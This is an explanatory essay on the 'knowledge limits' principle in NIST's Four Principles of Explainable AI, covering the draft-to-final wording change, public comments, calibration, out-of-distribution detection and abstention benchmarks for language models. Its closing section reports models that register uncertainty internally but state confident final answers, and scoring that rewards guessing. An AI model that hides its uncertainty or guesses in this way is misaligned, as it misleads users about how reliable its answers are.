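# The "knowledge limits" principle in NIST's Four Principles of Explainable AI

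## What the principle says and how its wording changed

Knowledge limits is the fourth of four principles for explainable artificial intelligence (AI) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2021. Under this principle, an AI system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. If either requirement isn't met, the system should withhold its output and give the reason.

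NIST is a measurement institute within the US Department of Commerce, not a regulator, and its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312) is not binding. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) apply the principles only to systems that somebody intends or needs to be explainable. They expect practical needs to determine how developers treat the principles, and they acknowledge that some developers will dismiss the principles. They intend the four principles as a starting point for later work on measuring explanations.

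Explainable AI is AI that supplies evidence or reasons for what it does, in a form that people can use. Demand for it comes partly from laws, such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and partly from the use of AI in decisions about diagnoses, jail sentences and loans. If a system refuses a loan, the first principle, Explanation, requires it to deliver or contain some evidence or reasons for the refusal or the process behind it, whatever their quality. Under the second, Meaningful, the people who receive the explanation must be able to understand it, so a refused applicant and a software engineer will need different ones. Under the third, Explanation Accuracy, the stated reasons must be the ones the system acted on. This is separate from whether the refusal was correct, since a system can rightly refuse a loan and still give false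 reasons for doing so.

All three take for granted that the system is working within its competence. Knowledge limits covers the cases where it is not.

NIST's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs by bird species. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It usually gives a confidence score with each answer, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these scores match actual accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the examples the system learned from.

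### An apple and a blurry bird

Phillips and colleagues describe two ways for a system to exceed its knowledge limits. The first is when the input is outside the system's domain, such as when a user gives the bird classifier a picture of an apple. The system could reply that it found no birds in the image and therefore cannot provide an answer, which they count as both an answer and an explanation. The second is when the input is within the domain but the system's confidence in its most likely answer falls below an internal threshold. For example, a picture of a bird may be too blurred for the system to determine the species. The system might reply that it found a bird but that "the image quality is too low to identify it".

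The reply about the apple is harder to produce than it sounds, because a classifier trained only on bird species has no category for anything else. It usually divides its confidence among the species on its list, with the shares adding up to 100%, and labels the apple as the species with the largest share. *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments* (Hadjimichael, 2020), written for a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, says such a model "cannot help but find a bird". The largest share can be very large, because the score ranks the species against each other and does not measure whether the picture belongs with any of them.

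### From "or" to "and"

NIST released a draft of the report in August 2020 and took public comments until October 15. In the draft, a system was to operate only under the conditions it was designed for "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence in its output", but the final text has "and" instead of "or".

Suppose the classifier's developers built it for photographs of birds and set 90% as the minimum confidence for an answer. When shown the apple, it returns "northern cardinal" with 99% confidence. The "or" wording allows that answer because the score is above the threshold, even though the apple is outside the designed conditions. For the blurry bird, its best guess is "house sparrow" with 35% confidence. The "or" wording allows that answer too, despite the low confidence, because the classifier was built for photographs of birds. The "and" wording rules out both answers because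 each meets only one of the two conditions.

| Photograph | Designed conditions | Sufficient confidence | "Or" (draft) | "And" (final) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp picture of a known species | Yes | Yes | May answer | May answer |
| Blurry bird, 35% | Yes | No | May answer | May not |
| Apple, 99% | No | Yes | May answer | May not |
| Apple, 35% | No | No | May not | May not |

The draft wording therefore allowed a system to operate if it met either condition. A system used under the conditions it was designed for could give an output even if its confidence in that output was very low.

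NIST probably did not intend the draft's "or" to let a system operate when it met only one of the two conditions. The bird classifier declines to answer in both of the draft's examples, and only "and" gives that result. The blurry bird example is conclusive because the classifier declines solely for lack of confidence. The apple example supports the same reading if being an apple is reason enough to decline, whatever the confidence score. A slip of logic would explain the draft's wording. A system has passed its limits if the input is out of domain or its confidence is too low, so it may operate only if the input is in domain and its confidence is high enough. The draft seems to have kept the "or" from the first rule when stating the second.

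At least one reader objected to this wording. Stephanie Tsuei (2020), a graduate student at UCLA who also worked on autonomous systems at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, wrote to NIST on September 26, 2020 and asked it to replace "or" with "and", especially for safety-critical systems. She argued that machine learning, in theory and in practice, assumes that the inputs a system meets in use come from the same distribution as the examples it learned from. An algorithm may do well on other inputs, but only by coincidence, so she argued that such uses call for extra testing. She compared this to aircraft certification, which requires more tests when a builder uses an off-the-shelf part in a way its makers did not intend.

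This argument gives a reason why high confidence should not let a system answer outside its designed conditions, as with the apple. Tsuei added that the confidence scores of modern neural networks often overstate their accuracy. The argument gives no reason why a system inside its designed conditions should withhold an answer when unsure, though the word "and" requires that too. Another commenter, John Hyatt (2020), treated the two cases differently. His proposed rewording, like Tsuei's, made the designed conditions a separate requirement, but it let an unsure system answer if it attached a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. Under Hyatt's version, the classifier must still refuse to classify the apple, but for the blurry bird it may list the most likely species with their probabilities.

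NIST made the change that Tsuei asked for, but it is unknown whether it did so because of her request. NIST lists more than fifty submissions on the draft, and in the final report's acknowledgments it thanks everyone who commented without attributing any change to a particular person. NIST also held a three-day online workshop with 563 attendees in January 2021, between the two versions. In its summary of the workshop, NIST said it expected to use both the comments and the workshop feedback to revise the draft, but it did not mention this sentence.

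The revision made the fourth principle stricter but mostly loosened the wording of the others. According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020), the draft called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs; the final text calls for them for "outputs and/or processes". The draft also called for explanations that "individual users" could understand, while the final text calls for explanations that the intended consumers can understand.

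Another revision widened the principle's scope by changing the definition of an output, which the draft had given as the result of a query. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) objected that an AI agent, such as a self-driving car, produces a stream of actions rather than a single reply. In the final report, an output can be an action, and automated driving is among the examples. That makes the principle harder to apply, because a car that reaches its limits at speed still has to do something, while a classifier can decline to name a bird without leaving its user worse off.

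### Withholding, signalling and documenting

Phillips and colleagues restate the principle several times in the final report, and the versions differ in what they require a system to do at its limits. The one-word change did not settle this.

Under the formal definition, the system operates only when both conditions hold, so it must withhold its answer beyond its limits. In the introduction, the system should instead "indicate when it is operating outside its designed conditions", which assumes it is still running where the definition would have stopped it. The section on the principle combines the two, so that a system identifies and declares its limits in order to avoid giving a judgment where one may be inappropriate. The chapter on risk discusses explanations that describe a system's limits and so reassure people that nobody is using it out of scope. A document written before the system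 is switched on could provide such an explanation.

For the apple scored at 99%, a classifier that withholds its answer gives no species name. One that signals may output "northern cardinal" with a warning that the picture looks unlike anything in its training data. If the developers have only documented that the product is for birds, the classifier labels the apple a cardinal without any warning.

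Hadjimichael noticed that the draft's closing discussion required a system only to express its limits, which is a weaker requirement than recognising and enforcing them. The final report still uses "expresses" there. According to the introduction, the four principles also do not pertain to a system's use during deployment. This fits the first three principles well enough but is hard to reconcile with knowledge limits, which concerns when a system operates.

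### How well people know their own limits

Phillips and colleagues also ask whether people meet the four principles, to set a baseline for machines. For knowledge limits, they draw on two kinds of psychological research. In some studies, participants estimate how well they did or will do on a task relative to other participants, for instance by predicting their score's percentile. In other studies, participants rate their confidence in a particular answer, and researchers check whether the confident answers are more often right.

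People do badly on the first test. Most misjudge their ability relative to others, a finding known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and experts are also generally poor at predicting their own accuracy. In a study of face perception, participants could not reliably predict their accuracy, but their estimates changed with the difficulty of the task.

People judge their own accuracy better when the question is about a single decision. They often know they have made an error before anyone tells them. Studies of eyewitnesses have repeatedly found only a weak relation between confidence and accuracy, but confidence does predict accuracy when questioning has not contaminated the memory and little time has passed since the event. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people can judge the accuracy of a given decision better than chance, but that this insight can be limited or weak.

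Doing better than chance is a weak test. A witness whose confident answers are right 60% of the time and whose hesitant ones are right 55% of the time would pass it, given enough answers to rule out luck, but would be of little use to a court. The Future of Life Institute had warned NIST that readers of the draft chapter might take human performance for an acceptable standard. The evidence also covers only the half of the principle that concerns confidence. The other half, which limits a system to the conditions it was designed for, has no real human counterpart, because people aren't designed for particular conditions. Phillips and colleagues set out to ask whether people know when to report that they do not know, but the studies they cite are about estimates of ability and confidence, not about people declining to answer.

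### The missing chapter on evaluation

The report's chapter on evaluation describes many methods for testing whether a system meets two of the other principles. To test whether an explanation is meaningful, researchers have given people a model's input, asked them to predict its output, and recorded their time and mistakes. To test whether an explanation is accurate, they have deleted the pixels it marks as important and measured how far the model's score falls. A separate chapter on algorithms covers the first principle.

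On the fourth principle, Phillips and colleagues write that they know of only limited work on developing and evaluating algorithms' knowledge limits, so "we do not discuss evaluating knowledge limits in this section".

Commenters had told NIST otherwise during the comment period. The Future of Life Institute responded to a similar passage in the draft by saying that the subject had a significant history in the literature, but under other names and across several subfields: uncertainty quantification, reasoning about uncertainty, and out-of-distribution detection. It supplied references and a replacement paragraph. The draft also discussed metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, in people. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), of the AI company Truera, pointed out that statisticians and machine-learning researchers already studied this topic as calibration. Tsuei's letter listed four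 papers on confidence and unfamiliar inputs.

The admission is therefore too sweeping if it means that nobody had worked on parts of the principle, but it is easier to defend if it refers to the principle as a whole. In the same replacement paragraph, the Future of Life Institute conceded that systems able to recognise and declare an out-of-scope input were "not prevalent today". Measuring calibration on pictures of birds also does not test how a system handles a picture of an apple.

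The report doesn't attach a number to "sufficient confidence" or give a procedure for choosing one. The threshold is "internal", which in practice leaves it to the developer. A developer who sets it at 50% and another who sets it at 99% can both claim to comply, and the report offers no test to distinguish their claims. When the draft came out, Phillips said in NIST's announcement that he doubted anybody yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. NIST planned to go on to a "metrologist's guide to AI systems", but the web page that describes this plan, *AI Research* (2020), now carries a notice that the page is no longer being updated.

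## What counts as a limit, and whether this is a principle of explanation

Applying the knowledge limits principle can mean withholding an answer, signalling a limit or documenting it in advance, and not all of these are explanations. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, and they count documentation as part of the process. Their examples include a model card, which is a short document describing a model and its appropriate uses, and an alarm whose pitch indicates something about a system's status. By this definition, a model card marked "for birds only" and a warning beside a doubtful answer are both explanations.

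A system that withholds its output can meet the formal definition, under which it "only operates" within its limits, without explaining anything. A bird classifier does this if it shows a blank screen in response to an apple. If it instead called the apple a cardinal and added a warning, it would explain something useful but break the definition.

NIST states that the principles do not pertain to usage during deployment. Taken literally, this leaves only the document, because a system can withhold or signal only while somebody is using it. Phillips and colleagues may simply have meant that the principles do not tell organisations how to use a system, which would leave room for warnings.

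The idea of describing limits in advance comes from the report's chapter on risk, which the 2020 draft did not have. Google (2020) argued in its comments on the draft that a model card can sometimes support better decisions than an explanation of each output. But users cannot learn from a document what is happening now. Roth (2020), of the University of Maryland, gave the example of a car's adaptive cruise control, which may fail when rain or snow obscures the camera. The manual can warn that this may happen, but the driver needs a message from the car when it does. IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional association, similarly wanted explanations to cover whether a system is operating within its bounds, and designers to tell people when not to trust it.

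### MITRE's objection

Hadjimichael, responding for MITRE, doubted that the principle belonged on the list because meaningfulness and accuracy are properties of an explanation, whereas knowledge limits is "a requirement that the system must govern its own usage". Hadjimichael suggested a rule that people should operate a system only under the conditions it was designed for, and called this rule reasonable, universal and not specialised for explainable AI. The rewording moves the duty from the system to its operators and leaves out confidence.

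Omaar and Castro (2020), of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, made a similar objection. They argued that the principle confuses explainability with accountability, and developers with operators. In their view, a developer who publishes an algorithm cannot foresee every harm it might cause, because harms in consumer finance differ greatly from those in healthcare. Only the operator, such as a border agency or an employer vetting applicants, can verify that a system is working under its designed conditions. They are right about uses, since an employer knows what job it is filling and the software may not have that information. But they are wrong about inputs, because no operator looks at every photograph in a batch of ten thousand, so a check for apples has to run inside the system.

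Phillips and colleagues took the opposite view in the final report, where a caption describes all the principles after Explanation as "the fundamental properties of those explanations". They reason that people can have confidence in a system's explanations if it indicates when it is outside the conditions it was designed for. They add that the principle can increase trust by preventing misleading, dangerous or unjust outputs. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a digital-rights group, had tied the principle more closely to explanation, arguing that even an accurate and meaningful explanation is incomplete unless it indicates whether the input and output fall within the system's knowledge limits.

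Suppose the classifier labels the apple a northern cardinal and explains that the object is red and has a rounded outline. Anyone can understand this explanation, and it may accurately describe why the classifier chose that label. But it omits the fact the user most needs to know, that the classifier had no basis for judging the picture.

Hadjimichael's premise holds for the formal definition but not for a duty to signal the system's limits. NIST could have answered the objection by rewriting the principle to require that each explanation indicate whether the system is within its limits. Instead, it tightened the rule about when a system operates.

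### Closed and open worlds

Hadjimichael also argued that the principle is either impossible to meet or useless. In a closed world, a model that has learned only to tell bird species apart has no concept of "not a bird", so it cannot recognise that it has reached a limit. In an open world, a low probability for every species may show that the answer is unreliable, but the scores then already indicate the limit, so the principle "has not added any benefit".

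The closed-world argument starts from a fact about how developers build such classifiers, which needs no experiment to confirm. But the lack of a "not a bird" category makes the principle impossible to meet only if nothing else in the system can detect the apple. The principle applies to systems, and a system can include a separate check on incoming pictures. Whether such checks work is an empirical question. The DEEL project team at IRT Saint-Exupery (2020), a French research institute, pointed out that if a separate system calculates the confidence, somebody must explain that system too.

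The open-world argument depends on another empirical premise, that strange pictures get low scores. It also assumes that a low score tells the user enough. The Future of Life Institute disagreed with that assumption and wanted NIST to treat a bare score, even a probability, as inadequate, because it combines many dimensions of uncertainty into one number. For example, an input may be a hard case within the model's competence, near a decision boundary where the model switches from one answer to another. Or it may lie far from everything the model learned, which suggests that conditions have changed since training or that the model is wrong for the task.

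For example, the program might give its top species a score of 50% both for a bird that could be either of two similar sparrows and for the apple. The user could ask an expert to choose between the two sparrows, but would need a different program to identify the apple.

Hadjimichael could reply that the argument was about the scores for every species, not only the highest. Those scores do separate some cases, since 50% for each of two sparrow species looks different from a probability spread thinly over two hundred species. But a badly blurred image of a bird can produce the same thin spread as an image of an apple, and NIST uses those two cases to illustrate its two kinds of limit.

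Softmax, the usual formula for turning a classifier's raw scores into percentages, also discards some information because it depends only on the differences between those scores. With two species, raw scores of 10 and 9 give 73% and 27%, and so do raw scores of 2 and 1. If low raw scores meant that the picture barely resembled either bird, the percentages would not show it. The DEEL team told NIST that softmax output is not a network's confidence unless developers have used a specific training procedure, and advised against using such scores to exclude decisions when the model was not trained for that.

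The Future of Life Institute observed that a typical classifier is both open-world, in the inputs it may receive, and closed-world, in the answers it may give. It accepts any picture but always returns one of the species it learned. It could therefore give a low score to one picture of an apple and a high score to another, and a user who relied on low scores as a warning would get no warning about the second.

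### Design limits and capability limits

NIST's definition does not distinguish between a system's design limits (the bounds of what its developers built or approved it for) and its capability limits (the bounds of what it does reliably). Hadjimichael observed that many systems work well in ways their designers never intended, and that users want a tool to stay within its capabilities, which may not match its design. If the bird classifier turned out to be good at naming the birds in museum paintings, the definition would forbid this use even though the answers were right. Conversely, the classifier might not work on night-time photographs even though its developers meant it to.

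Tsuei's comparison with aircraft parts gives a reason to enforce the design limit anyway. Until somebody tests the classifier on paintings, nobody knows whether its early successes were luck. After the tests, the developers could approve the new use. NIST's section on knowledge limits seems to allow for this, because it refers to cases that systems were not "designed or approved" for. The formal definition mentions only design, so it would rule out using the classifier on paintings however well it did in the tests.

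Other commenters questioned how NIST had sorted the limits. Boggs (2020), of the defence contractor Leidos, argued that the blurry bird shows an information limit, because the picture lacks the detail needed for a reliable answer, and that a true knowledge limit would be a sharp picture of a species the system never learned. Boggs asked NIST to recognise out-of-domain inputs, information limits and knowledge limits as three separate categories. The distinction affects the remedy, since a better camera fixes the blurred picture but the unknown species calls for more training data.

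The unknown species can also pass both of NIST's tests. It is a bird, so it is within the domain, and if the classifier confidently mistakes it for a related species, the confidence score meets the threshold. NIST's section on the principle would still cover this error, because it includes any case in which a system's answers "are not reliable". The definition uses confidence in place of reliability, but a system can be confident when its answers are unreliable.

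Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, pointed out that NIST had cited no literature for its two categories and asked for a source or a justification. They also listed things an explanation might need to include, some of which fit neither category. One is that the system has reached a limit its designer set by hand. For example, if a lender caps every recommended loan at $50,000, a loan officer who sees that figure ought to know whether the model calculated that amount or hit the cap.

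In *Feedback Notes for NIST on Explainability*, Di Maio (2020) asked where the notion of knowledge limits came from. Di Maio argued that reasoning with limited knowledge is a defining characteristic of intelligent systems, and that open systems keep acquiring knowledge, so a knowledge limit suits only a closed database. But even if the limit moves, the system still has one when someone asks it a question. The argument works better against documents, which can go out of date whenever the system changes.

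The final report comes closest to giving a source for the principle in its risk chapter, which cites the Federal Reserve on model risk and includes use beyond a model's knowledge limits in that risk. This passage supports having a principle about misuse, but not dividing limits into NIST's two kinds.

### Confident, in scope and still wrong

Datta and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on a lot of data can confidently reflect human biases. A confidence threshold will not catch this. They wanted NIST to say more about bias under the knowledge limits principle, by analogy with people who acknowledge their biases and try to compensate. They also wanted organisations to measure disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups, before adopting any AI system.

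Calibration doesn't reveal bias in the decisions a model learns to predict. A model trained on the hiring decisions of managers who favoured men is well calibrated at the 90% level if those managers would have hired 90% of the candidates it scores at 90%, but it is still predicting a biased judgment. Each application may also look ordinary, so the system has no reason to flag a limit when it scores one. The bias shows up only when somebody compares results across groups.

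The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted explanations to help people assess whether a tool is fit for the use they intend. It gave the example of a hiring tool, which may score people on factors that correlate with traits in its training data. Employers and job seekers may be unable to judge whether the tool measures the ability to do the job. Such a tool can be wrong for the purpose even when all its inputs are within the system's limits.

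| Case | Does a check on designed conditions stop it? | Does a confidence threshold stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Yes | Only if the score is low |
| Blurry bird | No | Only if the score is low |
| Sharp picture of an unlearned species | Only if the conditions list the species | Only if the score is low |
| Hiring model that repeats past bias | Not if the use is the intended one | No, if the model is confident |
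| Bird painting that the classifier names correctly | Yes, although the answer is right | Only if the score is low |

There is a case for keeping bias and fitness for purpose out of the principle. If knowledge limits covers every way a system can be wrong, it no longer marks a boundary. Phillips and colleagues list mitigating harmful bias as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI, alongside explainability, and it seems reasonable to measure bias there. Disclosing bias is harder to separate from knowledge limits, because a model card that left out a known bias would mislead people about where the model is reliable.

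### A partial answer or none

Even when a system has clearly reached a limit, withholding an answer may be the wrong response. Hyatt wanted to let an unsure system answer with a calibrated estimate, such as 50% on one prediction, 25% on another and 5% on each of five more. People take calculated risks on imperfect knowledge all the time, Hyatt argued, so an uncertain answer can be more useful than none if the stated uncertainty is a good estimate of the true uncertainty. Hyatt accepted that some uses permit only a yes or no given with high certainty.

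The argument is strongest when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the classifier is used to detect eagles near a wind turbine, and hitting an eagle is a hundred times as bad as stopping the blades unnecessarily. The operator should then stop the blades whenever the chance of an eagle is above about 1%. A classifier with a 90% threshold would withhold its answer at 50%, when the operator should stop them. The operator could stop the blades whenever the classifier withholds an answer, but that would include every blurred image of a pigeon. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, which the developer may not know. This is a reason to give the operator the probability.

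The consultancy PwC (2020), on the other hand, doubted that a passenger in a self-driving car would be happy to hear that the car is 65% sure it sees a pedestrian. It suggested that limits may be more practical in the overall process than in the model, for instance as a prompt to take control of the car when conditions worsen. This is compatible with Hyatt's proposal, which also covered outputs that go to another system, so the car's planning software can use the 65% even if the passenger can't.

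Hyatt's proposal requires the uncertainty estimate to meet all four principles. The estimate would then need its own explanation and knowledge limits, and so would any estimate of how far to trust it. Hyatt did not suggest where a developer should stop.

NIST adopted none of these changes to the principle. The final report keeps the division into two kinds of limit, without a citation, and still uses the blurry bird to illustrate low confidence. The classifier's sample reply does not list likely species, and the section on the principle does not discuss bias or fitness for purpose.

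The Future of Life Institute was much more positive, calling knowledge limits "perhaps the most important principle offered in the document" and saying that other discussions of explainable AI often neglect it. Its main reason was safety, since developers and users may be able to identify an algorithm's limitations before they cause significant harm. Phillips and colleagues lend this some support in their conclusion, writing that a system outside its knowledge limits has reduced value even if it provides an explanation.

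The Institute also thought that treating knowledge limits as one concept would help people understand and communicate a system's limits. Boggs's categories suggest that users could not tell from a single "limit reached" warning whether to take another photograph or find another program. Hadjimichael could accept the whole argument from safety, since a rule can prevent harm without being about explanations. The Institute's better argument for calling knowledge limits a principle of explanation is that users need to know where a system's uncertainty comes from.

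## How a system can detect its own limits

The two requirements of the knowledge limits principle correspond to technical problems that researchers mostly study separately. To meet the requirement of sufficient confidence, a system needs calibrated confidence scores and a rule for abstaining, or declining to answer, when the score is too low. The closest match for the requirement about designed conditions is out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods that try to recognise inputs unlike the training examples as they arrive.

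An input can resemble a system's training data and still fall outside the conditions the system was designed for, because the data developers collect may not match the uses they built or approved the system for. If they collected bird pictures from the web, some will be paintings, so a new painting will resemble the training data even if they approved the classifier only for photographs. If they approved it for night-time photographs but collected none, a night-time photograph will fall within the designed conditions but differ from the training data. A detector that receives only the picture also has no information about how the classification will be used, such as whether a photograph of an eagle came from a hobbyist or from the control system of a wind turbine.

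### Calibration and the cost of abstaining

To measure calibration, researchers group a classifier's answers by confidence score and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose 500 answers have scores of about 90%, another 500 have scores of about 60%, and 300 answers in each group are right. Both groups are then 60% accurate, so the gap is 30 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 15 points.

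Tsuei's letter to NIST cited Guo and colleagues (2017), who found that confidence scores matched accuracy well in older neural networks but not in modern ones such as ResNet, a widely used design for classifying images. In one of their examples, only 60% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right. They also showed that developers can improve the confidence scores after training without making the classifier less accurate. One way is to divide all the raw scores by the same number before softmax turns them into percentages. If a classifier gives three species raw scores of 14, 9 and 8, softmax gives the top one 99.1%. Halving the raw scores lowers this to 88.3% without changing the order of the species.

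Abstaining below a confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A classifier that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would withhold either all of its answers or none.

Even then, a threshold withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The developers set a threshold that withholds the 200 least confident answers, 60 of which are errors. The remaining 800 answers include 40 errors, a rate of 5%. But the threshold also withholds 140 right answers, more than two for every error it prevents. (Withholding 200 answers at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at 10%.) Whether the threshold is worthwhile may depend on whether someone,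 such as an ornithologist, looks at the 200 withheld images.

A developer could publish a classifier's error rate for every share of images it might answer, not only for the share it answers at the chosen threshold. Buyers could then compare two classifiers at the same share, even if one developer had set the threshold at 50% and the other at 99%.

### Softmax and energy scores

The simplest way to detect a strange input uses the same confidence score. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline that treats an input as out of distribution if its largest softmax percentage is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this baseline is still highly competitive with the many methods that followed.

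The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. To calculate the energy, one takes the exponential of each raw score, adds the results, takes the logarithm of the sum and puts a minus sign in front:

energy = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

Suppose an apple gets raw scores of 8, 3 and 2 for three species. The exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 7, which add up to 3,008. Softmax divides the largest by the sum and gives 99.1%. The energy is minus the logarithm of 3,008, or about −8.0. Now suppose a cardinal gets 14, 9 and 8. Each exponential is about 403 times the apple's, so softmax again gives 99.1%, but the energy is about −14.0. A rule that rejected any picture with an energy above −11 would accept the cardinal and reject the apple.

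These scores are invented, and unfamiliar inputs may not score low in practice. Training teaches a classifier to tell species apart, but it doesn't ensure that an apple gets low raw scores. If being red and round helps distinguish cardinals from other birds, an apple may get a very high score for cardinal.

Tests on real images show little benefit from using the energy score instead of the softmax baseline. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared 11 detectors on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, the usual level in this field, and counted how many strange images it also accepted. On average across 11 classifiers and five sets of strange images, the softmax baseline accepted 61.5% of the strange images and the energy score accepted 63.4%. On CIFAR-100, a collection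 of small images in 100 categories, the energy score did slightly better, accepting 80.7% compared with 82.1% for the baseline.

Results differ widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Another common measure is the chance that a detector ranks a random strange image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, the energy score's result on this measure ranged from 52.5% with one classifier to 90.4% with another.

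Other detectors use values from inside the network. A classifier represents each image as a long list of numbers, called features, shortly before its final layer produces raw scores. A detector can measure how far these features lie from the average features of each category. The best detector in Lee and Kang's comparison, their own VarRatio score, works this way. It missed 41.8% of strange images on ImageNet and 72.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it missed 60.4% of the strange images that most resembled the familiar ones and 29.5% of the rest.

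False alarms are also a problem when strange inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are not birds, a detector with VarRatio's average results on ImageNet would catch about 58 of them. It would also reject 5% of the 9,900 pictures of birds, or 495, so about nine in ten of its rejections would be wrong.

### Why detection falls short

Li and colleagues argue that such results follow from what the detectors measure. Softmax and energy scores measure how confident a classifier is in assigning one of its categories, and feature distances measure how unusual its internal representation of the input is. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them because the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

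Their experiments show that detectors can miss unfamiliar images and flag familiar ones. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because the training didn't require separating cats from dogs, the network's features for the two overlapped, and a detector based on feature distance ranked dogs as less familiar than images of the trained classes only 53.7% of the time. On ImageNet, familiar photographs that showed several objects produced high uncertainty because more than one label was right, and confidence scores could barely separate them from unfamiliar images.

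One remedy is to add the category that the bird classifier lacks, "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra category worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Errors fell slowly as models grew larger. On a hard set of images, even the largest model they tested left an error of more than 5% that no detector could remove, because some unfamiliar images had features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.

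Training a network to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. This matters for knowledge limits because developers often want a system to handle such conditions. For example, if a bird classifier's detector flagged every photograph from a new model of camera, the classifier would reject photographs that its users want identified.

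Developers can also fit a detector to examples of strange inputs, but Lee and Kang found that the usual way of testing such detectors is misleading. When they fitted a detector to half of a set of strange images and tested it on the other half, it missed only 5.0% on ImageNet. When they fitted it to the other sets instead, so that the test images came from a new source, it missed 35.3%. On CIFAR-100 the figure rose from 26.2% to 79.8%, which was worse than VarRatio with no fitting. The detector had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. A developer who fitted a detector to one collection of fruit pictures and tested it on more pictures from the same collection could overestimate it in the same way without noticing.

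A more accurate classifier does not reliably make detection easier either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ResNet design, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level that standard training reaches, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every version. A developer who retrains a classifier to identify birds more accurately should therefore retest its detector.

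Theory gives some reason to expect these difficulties. The training set is the same whether the strange inputs will be apples or paintings, and a boundary that excludes one may admit the other. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which continues work from 2022, Fang, Li and Liu studied when an algorithm can learn to detect strange inputs with close to the lowest possible error, given enough examples. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. They also found that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

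*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turned several negative results into positive ones by weakening the definition of learnable. The strict definition requires one number of examples that is enough for every distribution under consideration, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the distribution. The weaker guarantee is less useful to a developer, who does not know the distribution and so cannot tell when there are enough examples.

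The theorems and tests show that no detector can be guaranteed to catch every strange input, but a detector can still be useful for a known set of them. Hadjimichael's closed-world argument is therefore too strong, since detectors do catch many strange images. The open-world reply that low scores reveal the limit fails for most of the strange images in these tests.

### Language models

Developers can write down what a bird classifier is for, but a general-purpose language model accepts any question, so the conditions it was designed for are hard to state. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system whose conditions would be clear. It would answer questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate (state a plausible falsehood) and would satisfy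 the knowledge limits principle almost perfectly, but it would be a poor substitute for a general assistant.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also less helpful here, because a question can look ordinary even when the model doesn't know the answer. A request for an obscure person's birthday looks like a request for Einstein's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has had only its initial training on text can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) studies rare knowledge by asking models about concepts that do not exist, and finds that a model's behaviour on these questions reliably predicts its behaviour on questions about rare real concepts.

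*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is the largest test of abstention. It tests 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, some depend on personal opinion, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers made further examples by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems.

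Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. A caveat or a partial answer could count as an abstention, so a model could pass by signalling a limit without withholding its whole answer.

Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did only slightly better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. NIST asks systems to identify and declare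 their limits, and these models fail at least partly at declaring them.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored for models guessing when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining is worth nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. Training models to do well on such tests therefore rewards guessing.

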